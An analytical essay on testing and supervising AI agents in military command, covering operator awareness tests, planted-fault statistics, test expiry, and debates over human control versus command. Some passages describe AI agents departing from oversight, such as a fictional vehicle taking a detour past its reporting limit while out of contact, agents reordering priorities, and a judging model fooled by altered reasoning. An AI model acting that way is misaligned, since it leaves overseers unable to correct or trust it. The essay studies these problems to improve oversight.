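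An officer who understands a system should be able to say what it is doing now, predict what it will do next, recognise when a situation is beyond its competence, and correct it in time. These abilities need separate tests, because an officer can know where every drone is and still fail to predict that half of them will leave.

### What approval rates hide

Headquarters already record approvals, so the approval rate is the easiest figure to get. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of which are bad. An officer rejects ten, including six of the bad ones.

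approval rate = 990/1,000 = 99%

share of bad recommendations caught = 6/30 = 20%

The officer approves the other 24 bad recommendations, which make up 2.4% of all approvals, compared with 3% without any review. The approval rate would also be 99% if the officer had rejected ten good recommendations and caught none of the bad ones, or if the software had made only ten errors and the officer had caught them all.

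Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record rejections and the reasons for them. These records would show that six of the ten rejections were sound, but they would omit the 24 bad recommendations that the officer approved.

### Pausing the simulation

The best-tested way to find out what an operator knows is to stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask questions about the situation. Endsley devised this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A tester might ask a commander which drones are searching the north bank, whether they are behind schedule, and which will have to turn back before they finish. The tester then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

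*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference, such as one between two displays, in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure rose to 94% for the 64 studies that used the technique as intended. These percentages may be too high, since researchers tend to publish successes. They also show only that the technique can distinguish better awareness from worse, not what score a commander needs.

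How testers use the technique matters. In the flight simulator experiment in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants turned away from the displays during six pauses to answer a total of 38 questions. But the pauses came at fixed points, and the researchers added all the correct answers into one score. A、single total can hide that an officer knows every position but not where anything is going.

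Testers can also ask questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The main technique of this kind detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and its scores partly reflect how busy people are. Self-ratings are even easier to collect, but they mostly don't match what people know. Moens and colleagues report an explanation, which is that people rate their confidence and workload instead, and rate themselves more highly after a success. So when a commander says after a successful exercise that he or she understood the system, this is very weak evidence that he or she did.

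SAGAT has weaknesses too. There is little evidence on whether it gives consistent results, and it requires pausing the task, which is impossible in a real battle. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) says measurement will also get harder as AI use grows, and calls for setting standards for measuring individual operators now, while systems are still comparatively simple.

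### Predictions, limits and corrections

To test prediction, the tester pauses the simulation, reveals a new event such as enemy vehicles on the east road, and asks the officer what the system will do in the next ten minutes. The score needs a baseline, because if the system changes its plan after only one event in ten, an officer who always answers "no change" will be right 90% of the time. The tester should therefore report how many of the changes the officer foresaw and how many predicted changes did not happen. Because plans vary between runs, the tester should also run the simulation from the same point many times. If the drones leave for the road in 14 of 20 runs, an officer who says they will probably leave has given a better answer than one who says they certainly will.

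A test of whether officers recognise the system's limits would mix ordinary situations with ones the system handles badly, such as snow if its image recognition has never processed any. In each situation, the officer would decide whether to rely on the system. The tester should count needless distrust as well as misplaced trust. The National Academies committee called for research on helping people see when a system is near its limits, particularly when the system cannot detect this itself. The test should therefore include cases where the software is wrong but reports high confidence.

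An officer can understand a fault and still correct it too late. Suppose a planted fault sends drones towards a school, which they will reach in 90 seconds. The officer notices after 40 seconds, works out the right order by 65 and sends it at 75, but the last drone does not respond until 100. Timing each step shows whether the remedy is a clearer alarm, simpler controls or a faster link. Richard and colleagues cite research on remote supervision in which the time available often mattered more than the operator's experience.

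### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose an officer catches every one of n planted faults. If the officer's true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. So after 29 independent faults and no misses, the tester can say with 95% confidence that detection exceeds 90% under those conditions. For any detection rate p, the number needed is

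n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(p)

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if the officer misses none |
|---|---|
| Detection above 80% | 14 |
| Detection above 90% | 29 |
| Detection above 95% | 59 |
| Detection above 99% | 299 |

A tester who allows one miss needs 46 faults to support the 90% claim, and one who allows two needs 61. The tester has to set the number of faults and allowed misses before the test, because an officer who can keep retaking it will eventually pass by luck. Even an officer who really catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a single miss is weak evidence of a bad supervisor.

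The figure of 29 has a precedent in a NASA standard for testing inspectors, where one method requires 29 flawed specimens. For aircraft, the equivalent measure is the crack size at which there is 95% confidence that inspectors will find at least 90% of cracks, according to AFGROW, a reference site on metal fatigue. The measure specifies a size because an inspector who finds every long crack may miss short ones. Similarly, an officer who catches 29 plans to bomb a hospital may miss a plan based on a six-hour-old weather report.

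The requirements "independent" and "under those conditions" are hard to meet. Twenty-nine plans that each send an infrared weapon through cloud test the same piece of knowledge 29 times. If the tester hides 29 faults among 60 recommendations, the officer will soon expect them. Keeping faults at 3% of the total requires about 967 recommendations, or 16 hours of work at one minute each. Even then, officers who know they are in an exercise will probably check more carefully than they would in the third month of a war. The tester could reduce this effect by spreading the faults over several weeks of routine training without announcing them.

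### What Richard and colleagues found

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing testing methods can justify in agents used for command and control. They divide the case for any system into a claim, the evidence, and an argument connecting the two. A claim might be that drones will stay away from schools, and the evidence might be 500 test flights without a violation. The argument would then be the reasons to think those flights resemble flights in wartime. They think this argument is the weak part for agents, so even if a system passes every test, the results may reveal little about how it will behave in the field.

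Researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices, ranging from testing single components to monitoring after deployment. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each method, they identified what it assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they grouped into four clusters, and all eight hold less well for AI agents.

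| Cluster | What established tests assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents compose new actions as they work |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose what to look up |
| Specifiability | Tools and connections are fixed before deployment | The system can gain more of them later |
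| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences carry through later steps |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes behaviour without a declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents interact through messages written as they run |
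| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can step in in time | Memory, variation and delegation make it harder to follow and leave less time |

For the first three clusters, Richard and colleagues derived ten claims that a tester would have to support before relying on test results.

| Cluster | Claims to support |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The system has a bounded mission; testers can recognise a bad plan even when its result looks acceptable; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
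| Stability | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach every affected part of the system in time |
| Composability | Testers have re-established confidence in the parts for the whole; they can observe and test messages between agents; they can trace failures and the spread of errors; they can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the group |

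They call supervisability the largest gap, but they derived no claims for it. One reason is that supervisability concerns the operator and the system together, so evidence for it has to come from experiments on people, which their collection of testing practices did not include. The other is that nobody can judge whether an officer relies on a system too much without first measuring how reliable it is, which is hard when the system is unstable.

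The first reason is about the scope of the study. The second is a real obstacle, but it affects some tests more than others. A tester can plant a fault and measure whether the officer catches it, whatever the system's overall reliability. But to test whether officers recognise the system's limits, someone has to find those limits first.

The review uses public evidence, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. Classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, and formal documents tend to omit the informal methods experienced testers use. Richard and colleagues chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and testing methods, without testing a command system. Their findings therefore show what the public record does not support, but do not show that any particular system is unsafe. Some work extends beyond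 these countries, including a dialogue described by CNAS (2024), an American think tank, in which experts from China, the United States and elsewhere looked for shared principles for testing military AI.

Other public documents suggest the same. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon's department-wide testing policies were not fully consistent with leading practices, which include testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the things to test, but leaves problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

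### How test results expire

Armies usually repeat a test when someone changes the equipment. Agents can change without anyone declaring it.

Suppose an officer passes the 29-fault test on a planning system in March. By June, the system has stored three months of its own conclusions, including that a certain bridge is usually clear, and it proposes routes over that bridge more often. Nobody orders a new test because the records list the same model, software version and tools. Freezing the system's memory would keep the March result valid but defeat the purpose of having a memory. The officer's knowledge of the system also becomes less reliable over time.

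Variation between runs makes such changes hard to detect. If the system sent drones to the east road in 12 of 20 runs in March and 17 of 20 in June, chance could plausibly explain the difference. The same percentages over 200 runs in each month would leave little doubt that its behaviour had changed. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to measure ordinary variation first, by running the same task repeatedly while keeping the model, tools and starting memory fixed.

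Adding a new agent can immediately make the test results out of date. In a hypothetical case from Richard and colleagues, an allied nation connects its own system to a coalition's orchestrator, bringing different rules of engagement and a different chain of authorisation. The list of tested components is then wrong, and testing only the new agent doesn't fix this. Richard and colleagues would reopen the assessment of the whole group whenever its members or structure change. An officer who could supervise the old group would need retesting too.

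One way to notice quieter changes is to keep a frozen copy of the system as tested, feed it a sample of live inputs, and compare its plans with those of the system in use. Comparing the system only with its own recent behaviour is less safe, because a slow decline can go unnoticed if the baseline keeps updating. Nobody has established how much divergence should trigger a new test. Until someone does, Richard and colleagues suggest defining the conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

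### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave, but they think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature.

Developers of self-driving cars state the roads, weather and speeds for which they have designed a car, then test it within those limits. A headquarters could similarly limit a system's mission, claiming only that it advises on supply routes in one region. Wartime limits are harder to state because an enemy will try to create conditions outside them.

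Enforced limits depend less on predicting what the system will do. The kind of program that rejects unworkable plans can also check each action just before the model's output becomes a command, and block it if it breaks a rule. A program can enforce "No weapon release without a recorded authorisation", but "Protect the crossing" is too vague.

Testers could also claim that they can recognise bad steps even when the result is acceptable, or that runs vary only within a stated range. Checking every step is slow, so some researchers have language models do it. But Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judging model's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They think such judges are better suited to sorting cases than to certifying a system.

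A claim about supervision could be equally narrow. One example is that officers who have completed a certain course, and who review no more than 60 supply recommendations an hour, catch more than 90% of each of four kinds of fault within a minute. The claim would lapse after 90 days, or sooner if an agent joined the system. Testing it would take 116 planted faults, 29 of each kind, without a miss, and late corrections would count as misses. If 3% of recommendations contained planted faults, the test would take about 64 hours of reviewing, or four hours for each of 16 officers. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the same officer's results on different faults are not fully independent.

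## Human control, human command and the other proposals

The standard for passing a test of supervision depends on what the commander is responsible for. An officer who must be able to stop any unlawful strike fails if the correction arrives after the drones have fired, but one who only has to set sound limits beforehand may not need to make that correction at all. Campaigners, philosophers and soldiers disagree about which duty a commander should have.

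At 14:00, a major sends 40 armed drones to destroy rocket launchers on an abandoned industrial estate. The drones have an hour and may choose which launchers to attack. At 14:10, buses bring 200 people who have fled a nearby town, and they take shelter in the sheds. A drone films the buses, but at 14:12, before the major has looked at the footage, jamming cuts the major's link to the drones. The major hears about the buses by telephone at 14:20 but has no way to tell the drones. The link returns at 14:50.

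### Meaningful human control

Arms-control campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" since 2013. Their main argument is that somebody should have to answer for an unlawful killing, but that it is unjust to blame an officer who could neither foresee the strike nor stop it. Stop Killer Robots states in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that the user's "functional understanding" of the weapon is a key part of that control. Longo warns that without clear roles, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, who becomes a "moral crumple zone", like the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

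The phrase has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea, but they take four common elements from earlier reviews of it:

- The operator has the training and the information to make an informed decision.
- The operator can change or stop what the system does, and has enough time to take in the situation first.
- Thorough testing gives good grounds to expect predictable, reliable behaviour.
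- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to scrapping.

Functional understanding is less demanding than technical understanding. The major would have to know whether the software recognises people as well as launchers, and what the swarm does when the link fails, but would not have to know how the software recognises a launcher.

Hepworth and colleagues object that this kind of control needs a continuous link, which the enemy can attack. It also slows the machines to the speed of the person watching them. The major's control lasted twelve minutes. For the last two, the major had the link and the pictures but hadn't yet looked at them.

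A supporter can accept this and conclude that the major should not have sent the swarm to a place that people could enter. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. A swarm that stopped attacking whenever it lost contact might fall outside such a ban. But then the enemy could use a jammer to protect its launchers, including some that may be firing at towns.

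### Control without a link

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven described a form of meaningful human control that does not depend on a radio link. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible.

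In the major's case, the relevant reason is the ban on attacking civilians, and the relevant fact is that 200 civilians have arrived. A swarm that detects them and holds its fire meets the tracking condition, even though nobody is in contact with it. A system fails the condition if it doesn't show the buses to the officer, even if that officer approves every strike.

This version overcomes the objection about jamming, so the disagreement between supporters of "control" and supporters of "command" is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene, which makes the concept easier to reject.

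But the two conditions are hard to verify. A swarm could hold its fire in every test because it has learned to avoid buses, and then attack people who arrive on foot. Tracing is difficult when the work is divided among specialists. An engineer may understand the image recognition, a planner the estate and the major the law, while none of them understands how the parts will behave together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that a force in this position should not use the swarm. That reply is consistent, but it would probably rule out many systems made of interacting agents, including some that never lose contact.

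### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose that the machine act on its own within a commander's intent, as a subordinate unit does under mission command. The commander would keep authority over the mission and responsibility for its outcome. Accountability would then depend much more on the unit's training, certification, orders and reviews than on one operator's power to intervene.

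Their argument for this is based on jamming and speed. When jamming cuts off the radio, a unit can carry on only if it already has its orders and doesn't need permission for each step. And if a force buys machines because they react faster than people, making them wait for people defeats the purpose of buying them.

*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) takes the argument from speed much further. Lacey predicts that once AI can do every cognitive task as well as people, any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even supervising it, will lose. He expects this by 2035 at the latest, and he makes the claim most firmly about the decisive early engagements of a war. Speed matters a great deal when a missile is seconds away, but less when choosing to attack an estate where launchers have stood for days. So even if Lacey is right about air defence, his conclusion doesn't apply to most of a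 headquarters' decisions.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a route through trees and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey, and the vehicle may do it without asking. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. Partway through, the commander receives the notice and approves.

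Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working well, but it also exposes their proposal's main weakness. The commander approved a decision that the vehicle had already made. The vehicle could have turned round if the commander had disagreed, but a swarm that relaxes a limit on where it may fire cannot recall missiles it has already launched. The vehicle also set its limit aside while the commander was out of reach, which is when limits matter most. Hepworth and colleagues can answer that the 5% was only a trigger for consultation, and that they want machines to work within tested and certified bounds. The commander would then have to say in advance which limits the machine may relax and which are absolute.

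They also concede that one principle of mission command, mutual trust, does not carry over to machines. Following a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, they rate six principles for how well each applies to machines, and they give this one a "No". A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. They think one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and human oversight continues.

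Bunker had given a "Yes and No" to four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "Yes", largely because of their story. The story is weak support, since the vehicle interprets its orders sensibly only because they wrote it that way. The lack of trust may also matter more than they acknowledge. A captain who trusts a general will risk telling him that an order is mistaken, but a machine needs some other reason to object, which its designers have to supply.

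### Human command, machine control

"Mosaic warfare" is an American concept for fighting with many small units that commanders can quickly recombine. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm pair human command with machine control in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. A commander states the task and its limits, and software proposes which units should do it and how.

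Their response to jamming is to have commanders direct the units they can still reach, instead of relying on a network to keep a fixed hierarchy connected. If the major loses the swarm but a captain closer to the estate can still reach 15 of the drones, the captain takes charge of those 15. A captain who is cut off from headquarters has no planning staff, and the software is meant to make up for that.

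Soldiers may find this division of labour easy to accept. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where the machines gave direction. But command and control are hard to separate in practice. Choosing which drones to send sounds purely technical, but if the software sends the closest ones and they have poor cameras, it raises the risk to civilians.

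The captain also takes over a swarm he or she did not brief and inherits its conclusions, as an officer does at a change of watch. The other 25 drones remain unreachable, so the concept still needs a rule for them.

### Deciding in advance

Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different proposal, modelled on the advance care directive, which a patient can sign to set out which treatments to give if they later cannot speak. People would use an "advance control directive" to decide before a deployment what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. The major's directive might require the drones to cease fire and circle at 500 metres if they lose contact and see people on the estate.

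Authorising responses in advance lets people think them through while there is time, and makes it easy to identify who authorised each one. American staffs already do something similar with the decision support matrix, a table that pairs events they expect during an operation with responses they have already planned (E-International Relations, 2022). E-International Relations also cites the criticism that such fixed decision points can make command inflexible.

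Medical directives have the same weakness, since people write them for situations they can imagine. The major's staff might plan for civilians in the open but not for civilians inside a shed that also contains a launcher. A directive can handle unforeseen situations with a default, such as ceasing fire, but the drones would still have to recognise that the directive did not cover their situation.

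Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building authority into the software. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they argue that a final approval comes too late because software has already narrowed the choice, and that requiring approval at every step would sacrifice speed.

Annett and Giordano describe an agent's behaviour as a mixture of frequencies, A(f). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, much as an equaliser does with music. The resulting behaviour is, in effect,

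S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

If the standing mission has a weight of 1 and sudden opportunities have a weight of 0.3, the swarm stays on the estate when a truck speeds past the gate.

This is closer to an analogy than to a design, because Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a moral limit. The major's case also shows how the weights could go wrong. The rule against attacking civilians is permanent, but the arrival of civilians is a sudden local event. A swarm that damps its reactions to sudden events could keep the rule but respond slowly to the people the rule protects. Annett and Giordano would let the weights vary with context, which might solve this. But few majors could read and question a weighting function as they can a sentence such as "cease fire if you see people". Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility would have to extend to the system's designers.

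### Handlers and subordinates

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people should treat opaque military systems much as they treat working dogs. A dog handler cannot follow the animal's reasoning, but can know from long practice what it does well, what upsets it and when to keep it on the lead. If the dog bites a bystander, the handler is clearly answerable. Wood argues that calling the people who use such systems "handlers" instead of "users" makes their responsibility equally clear. He also thinks that a system which adapts to its surroundings will always be somewhat unpredictable, so waiting for a fully transparent one is futile.

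Wood borrows a distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A drone may find and hit vehicles almost every time without ever checking for civilians nearby. Another may strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. The major could trust the swarm to perform well and still have no reason to expect it to spare the people in the sheds.

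The comparison with dogs can mislead. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. The soldiers might mistake this for affection and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog. A software update can also change 40 drones overnight, which would make the handler's experience out of date. Wood grants that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point, with the parts that don't fit to be removed. The long joint training is probably the part most worth keeping, as long as the handler repeats it after each significant change.

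Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, thinks officers should command AI agents as subordinates. He has tried this in his basement, where dozens of agents look for underpriced computer hardware and keep working within his intent when he is unreachable. He recognises that an agent, unlike a soldier, does not become answerable when given an order, so the commander has to own every risk. He thinks trust should come from watching how agents perform when cut off.

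Nichols's own evidence shows how difficult that is. He reports that one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. People who succeed at hard tasks can usually do easy ones, and an officer who assumes the same of agents will misjudge them. Nichols therefore wants to qualify agents on the tasks of their mission. That would help the major if the qualification had included a crowd arriving unannounced. Buying graphics cards is poor preparation for this because purchasing mistakes aren't lethal.

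### What each position asks of the major

| Position | Before the mission | While the link is down | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Learn what the swarm does without a link; send it only if someone can stop it or it stops itself | The drones cease fire | Ask whether the major had the understanding, time and power to intervene |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Test that the swarm responds to civilians; identify someone who understands it | The drones hold fire because people are present | Trace any strike to a person in its design or use |
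| Hepworth and colleagues | Certify the swarm; state the purpose, the limits and when to report | The drones act within the intent and report when they can | Review any departure from the limits, with the whole unit accountable |
| Devitt | Settle and authorise a response to lost contact and to civilians | The drones follow the directive | Check the response against the directive, and the directive against the law |
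| Wood | Train the handler and the swarm together, including with crowds | The handler relies on that training | The handler answers for releasing the swarm |
| Annett and Giordano | Build the limits and weights into the software | The limits keep operating | Examine the design as well as the major's choices |
| Clark, Patt and Schramm | Plan who takes over if the major loses contact | Whoever can reach some drones commands them | Establish who commanded which drones, and when |
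| Nichols | Qualify the agents on this kind of mission while cut off | The agents act within the intent | The major owns the result |

From 14:20 the major knows about the civilians, but most of these arrangements don't use that knowledge. A swarm that ceases fire when it loses contact doesn't need it, and a captain who can still reach some of the drones can pass it on. Under the other arrangements, the safety of the 200 people depends on whether the drones detect them and respond correctly.

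Suppose that jamming cuts the link in 600 of 1,000 such missions, and that civilians have arrived in 30 of those 600. A swarm that always ceases fire without a link spares the civilians in all 30, but gives up 570 lawful attacks. Now suppose that the drones cease fire only when they report civilians, which they do in 90% of the missions where civilians are present and 10% of the others. They spare the civilians in 27 of the 30 missions and give up only 57 lawful attacks, but they attack with civilians present in the other three.

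A supporter of meaningful human command could call this a good trade-off, especially if the launchers are shelling a city. A supporter of meaningful human control could reply that nobody may accept the three on behalf of the people in the sheds. Better cameras would reduce the disagreement but not end it. Either way, the major needs to know those detection rates before launch, and they must come from tests against an enemy who hides launchers among people.

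### American rules

The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, was last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. E-International Relations notes that a 2021 Congressional Research Service report found the wording was meant to leave flexibility about what counts as appropriate.

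The directive also requires a system to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask for further instructions. The major's drones could stay on the estate, finish within the hour and still kill civilians. A lawyer might argue that such an attack did not match the major's intentions, but the drones would need some way to recognise this. The directive requires that trained operators find the controls readily understandable, but it does not specify how much they must understand about the system's behaviour, or what would prove that they do. Annett and Giordano similarly complain that it provides no doctrine for how human involvement should work.

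In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Officials were still revising it in late September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

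The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards less direct human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Neither the revision nor the report specifies which decisions are critical or what the person monitoring has to understand.

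### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their drafts now refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". In 2025, the chair asked whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, the major may have met the requirement at 14:00. If not, the mission stopped meeting it at 14:12.

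The December 2025 draft of CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) would allow states to use these weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, including the duty to take precautions in attack. That duty includes cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In the major's case, a drone's camera had captured the buses at 14:11 but no person was yet aware of them, which raises the question of whether their presence was already "apparent" under this rule.

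An earlier draft would have had states ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. States removed this wording, and in January Human Rights Watch asked them to restore it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the experts' final report, adopted in September, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement but does not mention any of those four qualities. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries also succeeded in removing a requirement for a person to verify targets identified by AI.

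In November, the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may recommend whether it should be legally binding. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that any one country can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Unless the experts restore the lost wording, a state could claim that its commanders exercise judgement and control without showing that they can predict or explain what their weapons do.

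### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" afterwards without giving details, while China, in its account of the talks, said AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

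In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen statements are less specific, since they do not specify which military decisions they cover. A person can also be "involved" in a decision without understanding it, as the major was when he chose the estate and ordered the attack.
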